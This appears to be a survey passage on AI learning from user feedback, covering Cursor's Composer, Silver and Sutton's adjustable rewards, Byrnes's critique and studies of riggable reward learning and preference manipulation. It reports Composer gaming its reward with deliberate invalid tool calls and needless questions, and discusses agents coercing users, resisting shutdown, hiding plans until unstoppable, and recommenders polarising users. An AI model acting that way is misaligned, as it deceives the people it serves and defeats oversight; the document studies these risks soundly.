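The team used these conversations to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and training made the rewrite more likely than the original. In the second, a language model summarised each user's past conversations in a "persona", noting, for instance, that the user likes statistics. A reward model then used the persona to score 64 candidate answers, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The persona is a person model written in words, so the designers supplied personal predictions instead of leaving the system to discover them.

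A separate AI judge estimated how often each user would prefer the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The figure rose from 32.5% before training to 54.9% with the rewrites and 52.5% with the persona-based rewards, when the trained models could also see a persona. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. Learning from complaints also raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Those complaints came from simulated users, who only pointed out which step of a solution seemed wrong, without giving the right answer.

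Real users sometimes contradict themselves or ask for something harmful, so Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original answer. Without this filter, the gain in the user-based evaluation fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

The experiment shows that users' complaints contain useful information, but it didn't test whether a model would game their feedback. The conversations were a fixed collection, so the model couldn't learn to influence what users wrote next. The users had been talking to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' replies. A system that learns continually from its own users would have opportunities to placate them.

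### Code that users accept or keep

Some coding tools already learn from their own users. The makers of Cursor train Tab, its code-completion feature, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

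$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it is worth showing only when $p$ is above 25%. To act well on this reward, the model has to distinguish suggestions above the threshold from those below it. The developers presume that it represents the probability of acceptance internally, or at least whether it exceeds 25%, though they didn't check. That would be a narrow person model, learned because the reward required it.

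The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This benefit came from a signal that users give without any effort. The result also shows that a tool can raise its acceptance rate a good deal by making fewer suggestions.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses what programmers do after they receive a code suggestion. The system, tested on a coding tool at the Chinese company Tencent, waits until the programmer has moved on to another part of the code. It then takes whatever code now stands where the suggestion was offered, trims it with the help of another language model, and trains the tool to imitate the result rather than to maximise a reward. Over five months, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's programmers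 and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company.

Dong and colleagues call acceptance an "un-gamifiable" measure, but Tab's results contradict this. In their own tool, though, the share of all code that the AI wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the tool didn't improve just by making fewer suggestions. Learning from the final code should be safer than learning from acceptance, because when a programmer accepts a bad suggestion and then fixes it, the tool learns the fix. But if the programmer doesn't notice the fault, the tool learns its own mistake as the right answer. The researchers also worry that some of the code people keep is a hasty compromise.

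Cursor has also applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

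The developers also found reward hacking. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file, and the training system discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it earned no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a fault because such questions are often welcome. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have collapsed, but the developers noticed the trend and changed the reward function.

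Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This fits a coding agent that won't write code, since its users can see that the work isn't done. Users who got flattery instead of advice from the April GPT-4o had much less reason to complain. Even at Cursor, the developers caught the needless questions through their own monitoring and decided what the reward should be instead.

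## Can users correct the reward function while the agent learns?

When Composer began asking needless questions, Cursor's developers noticed and changed its reward function. Silver and Sutton propose a system that would use feedback from users to make such corrections itself while the agent is working. If that worked, a flaw in any one proxy would matter less, because the reward would change once people started to complain.

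### The two loops

Silver and Sutton describe their bi-level scheme only in words, so any set of equations is an interpretation. In the simplest version, the agent measures signals $s_1, \dots, s_n$, such as steps and sleep, and its reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_w = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. It holds the weights fixed and looks for the policy that collects the most reward:

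$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_w(t)\Big]$$

The outer loop changes the weights to improve the user's feedback $F$ on the behaviour that results:

$$\max_w \; F(\pi_w)$$

Suppose a user says "improve my fitness". The reward starts with equal weights on daily steps (in thousands), hours of sleep, and the drop in resting heart rate (in beats per minute). The agent can persuade the user to follow either of two plans.

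| | Evening runs | Morning walks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (thousands a day) | 12 | 9 |
| Fall in resting heart rate | 4 | 3 |
| Hours of sleep | 6 | 7.5 |
| Reward with equal weights | 22 | 19.5 |
| Reward with a weight of 3 on sleep | 34 | 34.5 |
| User's satisfaction, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |

With equal weights, the inner loop settles on evening runs, and the tired user reports a satisfaction of 4. The outer loop then tries other weights, so the user doesn't have to work out how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. Once the weight on sleep passes about 2.7, the agent switches to morning walks and satisfaction rises to 8.

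A watch that takes one reading a minute supplies about 10,000 readings a week, while the user might give one rating. The scheme appeals to Silver and Sutton because they expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. But the outer loop is slow, because the user can judge new weights only after the agent has learned a new policy and the user has lived with it. If that takes two weeks, the outer loop gets 26 ratings a year, and a bad month at work could lower two or three of them.

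The idea comes from research on intrinsic rewards, which an agent generates for itself, for example when something surprises it. Silver and Sutton cite a 2004 paper on such rewards by Nuttapong Chentanez, Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh. Later researchers treated the intrinsic reward as something to learn, and adjusted it by following a gradient:

$$\frac{dF}{dw} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi_w}{dw}$$

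The factor on the right measures how a small change in the weights affects the agent's behaviour, and a program can compute it from its own learning rule. The other factor measures how that behaviour affects the final objective. In a video game, the objective is the score, which is easy to measure. In the fitness example, it is the user's satisfaction, so the program has to estimate this factor from a few noisy ratings.

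In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that one can also view human feedback as the agent's overall objective, with the adjustable reward as a means to it. This matters for safety because a system that maximises feedback could succeed by misleading the user, whereas an agent that only maximises $r_w$, while a separate process adjusts the weights, gets no reward directly from a good rating.

### Correcting mistakes before they grow

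Silver and Sutton accept that their agents would increase some risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent works alone for months, and an agent that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when its hardware fails or society changes, and could recognise that its behaviour was causing distress. Real-world trials, such as those for a new drug, take time, which might slow AI's self-improvement.

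Silver and Sutton's main argument for the adjustable reward is that a misaligned reward function can "often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". Their example is the well-known thought experiment in which an AI consumes the Earth's resources to maximise the number of paperclips. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the goal before production got that far. People similarly revise the targets they set for one another when somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton add that, as with human targets, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

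Correcting the reward function helps only if the correction comes before the harm becomes permanent. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a few days, and most of its users could carry on as before. A correction that took a few days would be too late for a patient whose pump had given ten times the right dose of insulin.

On Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, Hannah Fry put a similar problem to Silver. An agent told to minimise her resting heart rate would score very well if her heart stopped. Silver replied, in a passage Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that the person would give feedback that they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would choose a different combination of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous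 amount of research.

Relying on users to correct the reward function is reasonable when harm builds up slowly and feels unpleasant. Someone whose resting heart rate drifts from 60 to 40 may well feel dizzy and complain in time. This approach fails when a drug stops the heart within a minute, or when the user enjoys the harm or never notices it.

### Repairing a reward in simulation

Trial-and-error correction has worked in simulated tasks. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill started with four reward functions already known to produce bad behaviour.

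| Task | Flaw in the starting reward | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Run an insulin pump | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Drive a fleet of cars on a motorway | Counts average speed | Blocks the slip road so that nobody can join |
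| Water tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look wet |

Their method keeps the flawed reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

In each round, a new agent trains on the current version of $\hat r$. The method pairs records of its behaviour with records from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. A simulated person then picks the better record in each pair, and the method updates $g$ to fit the choices. If record A is worth $R_A$ by the true goal and record B is worth $R_B$, the simulated person prefers A with probability

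$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

so a record that is better by 2 wins 88% of the time.

Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the researchers keep $g$ close to zero on any pair that the original reward ranks correctly. Where the original ranking is wrong, they prefer lowering the reward for the worse record to raising it for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour. They weaken both preferences over the rounds in case that assumption is false.

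The repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. After two updates, the method did much better than five alternatives on three tasks and matched the best of them on the traffic task. Some of these alternatives learned a reward from scratch, which suggests that a flawed reward still contains useful information and is worth repairing. Each result is an average over three runs. The method also did at least as well as the alternatives when its reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so it doesn't seem to need a good reference policy.

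This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, but the simulated person judges records much better than a user would. It judges every record by the true goal, with random errors but no consistent bias. In the tomato task, its judgments are based on which plants are really wet, so the sprinkler can't distort them, though it could well fool a gardener looking at the same scene. In the insulin task, each record covers 20 days with a decision every five minutes, or 5,760 decisions, and few patients could say which of two such records was better. The researchers simulated the choices because getting enough of them from experts would have cost too much.

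The agents could also affect the person's judgement only by behaving differently, and nobody was harmed when they behaved badly. Even under these conditions, an insulin agent's performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained it on the finished reward for longer than they had during the repair. The correction covered the faults that agents had found so far, and the longer training seems to have exposed others.

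### Byrnes's case that correction will fail

Byrnes works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents of this kind. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably be such an agent, but he thinks their plan for rewards would produce one that treats people well only while doing so serves its own aims.

He begins with rewards that use no human feedback. If the reward is the step count on a wearable tracker, a capable agent could take the user's tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase recorded sleep, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

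Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent something new to manipulate, since it could force the user to give positive feedback. If the agent earned reward for signs of happiness, as Silver suggested to Fry, it could alter people so that they showed more of those signs. Silver's answer about the heart rate depends on the user remaining free to complain.

In Byrnes's reading of the two loops, a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" trains a small learner, which sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as body mass index, profits and Facebook likes. He acknowledges that the original description is vague and that he may have misread it. He objects that if every possible setting of the weights leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever way of choosing between them won't help.

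Developers already train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for quite a while. Eventually, though, he expects an agent to be good enough at planning to treat being switched off or edited as another obstacle to plan around. Its best plan might then be to behave well until nobody could stop it. A clumsy attempt to hide something could give developers an early warning, but he expects them to train such behavior away and believe they have solved the problem.

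### How capable the agent has to be

These steps require very different abilities. Misleading people into giving good ratings requires very little ability, as Williams and colleagues found with small chatbots. Using the paint shaker requires a robot or a user willing to help. Forcing people to give feedback requires power over them that a health assistant on a phone doesn't have.

How many reward weights are acceptable also depends on the agent's strength. In the earlier example of a step counter with a loophole, the step count was a good reward for an agent with up to 6.25 units of effort. For a weak agent, then, many acceptable weights exist, and an outer loop that finds them is useful. Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports Byrnes in that nearly every proxy is hackable, but it doesn't show that an agent of any particular strength would hack them all.

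Planning around correction is the most demanding step. The agent has to predict the correction, have aims that the correction would frustrate, and hide its plans from people who can inspect it. Silver and Sutton's design would help the agent predict the correction, because the agent's world model is meant to forecast both future rewards and what the user will say.

The argument also assumes that nearly all of the agent's motives come from reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks a friendly language model is probably not hiding indifference to people, because it gets most of its behaviour from imitating the writing of humans, most of whom have innate social drives. An agent that learned only from rewards would have neither human writing to imitate nor innate social drives. His criticism therefore applies more directly to the agent that Silver's company wants to build without human data than to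 a language model that receives some extra training on heart rates.

In a later post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives a reason for doubt that needs less extreme assumptions. If a reward depends only on outward behaviour, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. If a user complains each time they catch the assistant exaggerating, the assistant can avoid complaints by being honest or by exaggerating more carefully. Byrnes thinks human social instincts avoid this problem because they respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. He would like to give AI something similar but has no finished design.

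The same post describes a dilemma for anyone who keeps correcting an agent. The more closely training fits the agent's motives to the reward function, the more the agent will exploit errors in that function. If training stops early, the agent's motives will match the function only roughly, and it may behave unexpectedly in new situations.

### Objections to Byrnes

A commenter on Byrnes's first post thought that human feedback would fix cases like the paint shaker. They expected that an agent that tried to force approval out of someone during training would get negative feedback and learn not to. They were more worried that the agent would acquire some complicated aim that matched the reward in training but led to strange behavior afterwards. Byrnes replied that a chess program that has learned that losing its queen is bad can still discover the queen sacrifice. The commenter has a point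 about agents that learn only from what they have tried, because their early attempts at coercion would be clumsy and would reduce their reward. But an agent with a good world model could work out how to coerce someone successfully without making clumsy attempts first.

Another reader argued that reward hacking also makes AI less useful, so developers will have to solve it before they can build very capable agents. In reply, Byrnes imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising to press its reward button if, after a year of checking for lawbreaking, he could withdraw a billion dollars. He thinks an agent that cared nothing for him could do profitable work under this arrangement until it was able to seize the button. If he is right, commercial success won't show that developers have solved reward hacking. But his example also supports Silver and Sutton, since it implies that feedback given after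 a long and careful check can keep an agent honest for some time.

A commenter who tried to present Silver's view suggested that there will be time to fix such problems before AI can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes doubts this, partly because nobody can know that a safe reward function exists until someone finds one, although he guesses that one does. Developers caught Composer's evasions and GPT-4o's flattery, but these successes don't settle the disagreement, because Byrnes also predicts that correction will work at this stage.

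Sutton replied to the post on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton had asked why people feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet", and whether they were projecting their fears onto something unfamiliar. Byrnes objects that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also makes many predictions about agents that don't exist, and derives them from how the algorithms work. That seems right, so the paper's safety case and Byrnes's criticism should meet the same standard.

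### When the agent can steer what it learns

Some of the trouble appears in agents far too simple to deceive anyone. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe the learning process as a rule $P(R \mid h)$, which gives the probability that $R$ is the right reward function after a history $h$ of actions and observations. An agent with policy $\pi$ then tries to maximise

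$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The agent scores each possible future by the reward function it will have learned by then, which gives it an incentive to influence what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor". Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and earns ten times as much reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

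An agent may rig the learning process even when doing so loses reward under both possible goals. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her in order to end up with the easier goal, and gets 9 instead of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under either goal, because it avoids the penalty.

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it will learn on average. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it can't make banking more likely. But when the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of parent still determines its career.

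Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that this weaker kind of influence can be just as harmful. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

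The strongest condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function is a fact about the world and the agent's observations only reveal it. If $\mu$ stands for the way the world might be, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

This holds if the parents always agree. The child can ask either of them and learns the same thing.

The researchers tested these cases on a grid of 12 squares, with money north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and trained two agents by simple trial and error. The standard agent learned its goal from whichever parent it reached first. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

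| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, though her answer is certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
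| Always the same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling for an assistant that learns from feedback. Until it asks, the agent gives both careers equal weight, so it values the money at half of 10, or 5. Asking would commit it to medicine and a reward of only 1, so it does better by its own measure if it never asks. Similarly, a health assistant might earn more reward by not asking whether the user is happy with an easy plan. It could also time the question to influence the answer, since a user who has just slept badly will probably say that sleep matters most.

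The agent in the grid behaved this way because its objective counts reward under whatever goal it ends up with. It was model-free, had only 36 states to learn about, and used no deception or long-term planning. Silver and Sutton don't specify whether their agent would count future reward this way, and the alternatives have problems too.

In the fitness example, raising the weight on sleep to 3 increases the daily reward from 22 to 34.5, mostly because the weight itself is larger. An agent that scores future outcomes with the weights in force at the time would therefore gain by provoking a complaint about sleep. A designer could remove this incentive by rescaling the weights, but some goals would still be easier to satisfy than others. An agent that scores future outcomes with its present weights would value morning walks at only 19.5, so it would gain 2.5 a day by keeping the tired user from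 complaining. An agent that plans only a short way ahead would have less reason to provoke or prevent complaints, but it would lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### What the user would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. They would instead have it maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. Writing its own message then doesn't help, because that message isn't evidence of what would have been there otherwise. The counterfactual agent in the grid works this way. When the parents might disagree, it walks further than the standard agent to reach the mother, and earns about twice as much reward by the correct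 standard.

The drawback is that designers must choose in advance the default behaviour that the agent imagines in place of its own, and define exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, the process will "almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem for the two-loop scheme, because its main safety feature is that users can modify the reward at any time.

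For the fitness assistant, the default might be an app that records steps and sleep but gives no advice. The reward would then use the weights that the user would have chosen after a few months with that app. The agent couldn't influence those weights through flattery, nagging or a well-timed question, even if the user's actual preferences changed. But it would have to estimate answers that the user never gave, and nobody could check those estimates directly.

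The remedy would also discard some of the most useful feedback. By following the assistant's plan, a user may learn in the third week that evening runs keep them awake. With an app that only kept records, they would never have gone on those runs and would have had no such complaint. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise, a process that is "almost unriggable" but that people can still modify as the agent runs. For an assistant, this process would have to count the complaint about lost sleep but ignore praise that a user gives because the assistant has flattered them.

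## Whose judgement counts if the agent changes what people want?

An assistant that plans someone's meals or exercise can change what that person cares about as well as learn it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

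Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat better. It soothes her, and she eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request. Her ratings accurately measure how she feels, but the assistant's behaviour changed the preferences behind them. The assistant therefore changes the goal itself, whereas the child who rigged its career advice by choosing a parent changed only what it learned about a goal.

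### A person whose reward function can change

Carroll and colleagues add one variable to the usual description of reinforcement learning. Besides the state of the world $s$, there is the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as their wants, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, and an action $a$ can change both the world and the person:

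$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A policy is optimal for a given $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every $\theta$ that the person could come to have. If Alice gave up jazz for chess but still wanted the same meals, the change would make no difference to what a meal-planning assistant should do. Her change of mind about fast food does make a difference, because she wants the assistant to do opposite things before and after it.

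### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system repeatedly chooses between showing Bob conspiracy content and doing nothing. Showing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Suppose it chooses once a day.

| | Bob's natural rating | Bob's rating as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |
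| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see it.

An agent could add up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it each day. Over $n$ days, doing nothing gives a total of $10n$. Showing the content every day gives $-100$ on the first day and $100$ on each later day, for a total of $100(n-2)$. Doing nothing gives the higher total over two days, 20 compared with 0. Influencing Bob gives the higher total over three days, 100 compared with 30, and over thirty days, 2,800 compared with 300. If the agent discounts future reward and has no end date, influencing Bob gives the higher total whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.55, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would influence him.

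Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this outcome if he starts in his natural state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the agent will keep him one and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same.

An agent that serves someone's initial wants can also make them miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him. He then becomes a poet and hates it. An agent that serves his original ambition will keep him writing, although he now rates each day at −10.

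### Which Bob the proposed rewards consult

The signals that Silver and Sutton propose include live satisfaction scores. These scores, like the clicks that train many recommender systems, correspond to adding up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it. A reward function that the user sets once at the start corresponds to using the initial preferences.

If later feedback updates the reward function and the new version scores only new behaviour, the agent again pursues satisfaction as the user feels it at the time. If the user instead rates the whole year in December, they judge everything by their December preferences, including whatever the agent did to shape those preferences. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles this second case, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

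If the assistant's reward were based on Alice's resting heart rate, it would gain little by soothing her. But it might still change what she wants to get her running, and someone must have decided that her heart rate matters more than her wish for a burger.

Live scores have a further weakness, which the paper illustrates with a second set of numbers. A person in their original state rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate the same two actions at 25 and 20. They prefer to be left alone by the same margin in both states, but an agent that adds up live scores will influence them at every step except the last, because the influenced person rates everything higher. A health assistant could similarly gain reward by making its users more generous raters.

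Defending live scores requires assuming that a point from the original Bob counts the same as a point from the later Bob. On that assumption, one might argue that the agent has done Bob a favour if he really does enjoy his new life ten times as much. But if the original Bob had known how the agent would add up the scores, he could have rated the content at −10,000 to protect himself, and the later Bob could have raised his own rating in reply. We couldn't tell from the scores alone which of them was exaggerating.

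### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue when a person's wants may change.

| Objective | Whose wants score the agent's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's wants at each moment | Influencing Bob pays over three days or more |
| Final | The person's wants at the end | Influencing Bob pays even over one day |
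| Initial | The person's wants at the start | Bob can get locked in, and Derek is miserable |
| Natural shifts | The wants the person would have developed without the agent | Derek is still miserable, and the agent can't aim to improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The person's wants at each moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
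| Myopic | The person's present wants, one step ahead | The agent can't plan, and still keeps an influenced Bob influenced |
| Privileged | One set of wants that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still turn the person against it |
| Unanimous | Every set of wants the person could have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The last objective, which the paper calls ParetoUD, allows a policy $\pi$ only if each possible version of the person considers it at least as good as having no agent:

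$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{no agent}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The agent picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This protects Bob, since his natural self objects to any conspiracy content. It would also prevent much useful work, because people hire coaches, tutors and therapists partly to change them. Even "no agent" can be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may influence the reader.

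Another example suggests that adding a ninth formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone when her AI personal trainer considers nudging her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. These numbers are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

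A natural objection is that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether the agent misled anybody. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. In their model, Alice can't directly express a preference about how her wants change, which she might well care about. For instance, she might be happy to change her mind about food because she read new research, but not because her assistant wore her down.

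### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues find that the effect of the horizon is more complicated than the example of Bob suggests. That example makes the long horizons Silver and Sutton want look dangerous. A longer horizon does make more kinds of influence possible, since an agent that looks one step ahead can't plan a fifty-step campaign of persuasion. It also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first.

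They prove a general version of this second point for a person with two possible reward functions, assuming that actions have predictable effects and that the change from one reward function to the other is irreversible. If the average reward the agent can get after the change exceeds the best average without it, every optimal policy changes the person over a long enough horizon. This condition is easy to meet because the changed person only has to be slightly easier to please.

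But a long horizon can also discourage influence, because the agent takes its later harmful effects into account. Clickbait gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so an agent that looks only one step ahead serves it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The same change might also let a system learn how to addict its users, which takes longer than getting a single click.

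### Recommenders that changed simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested whether training would produce this kind of influence. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and made users more likely to choose items that pointed the same way. Tastes also drifted towards whatever users expected the system to offer. All the users started with tastes near 130 degrees. They chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there.

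The researchers trained one recommender with a long horizon and another with a horizon of only one step. They then used three methods to score the items users chose.

| Tastes used for scoring | Long horizon | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 |
| Users' initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| Tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 |

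The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement and moved users' tastes into one small region of the circle. What users ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but much less.

The researchers also trained a network on users' past choices to predict how their tastes would change under a recommender they had never used. The network's forecasts ranked the tested recommenders in the right order. A company might therefore use such a model to detect harmful influence before releasing a recommender, but an agent could also use it to plan that influence.

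An agent can learn to change people even with a much simpler model of them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a model-free agent to recommend 30 political articles in a row from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, with clicks as its reward. The agent kept only six counts for each user: how many articles it had recommended from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Showing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

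With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which made them more partisan, and spent the second half recommending left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't try to polarise centrists, who were unaffected by this tactic. It also used the tactic on types of user it hadn't met in training.

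A simple rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much reward as the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training still led to that strategy. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a designer who ruled the strategy out would have lost few clicks.

Both experiments show that ordinary reward maximisation can lead an agent to change people when it is able to and doing so increases its reward. They don't show how often those conditions hold, since the researchers chose how their users would react. The polarisation rule has some support from research on social media, but real opinions depend on much more than a feed.

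### Evidence from real users

It would be hard to justify training a system to change real people's wants just to see whether it could, so most field evidence concerns systems that nobody trained for this purpose. That evidence shows whether people can be influenced, not whether an agent would try to influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes two older examples from Facebook. It reports that altering the feeds of 689,003 users shifted the emotions they expressed, and that people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

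*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

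| Topic of conversation | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the topic caused the differences between groups. However, no group went without a chatbot, and the analysis includes fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so those who disliked the daily chats may have dropped out. Participants also only stated their preferences, and the researchers did not track whom they turned to when they were upset.

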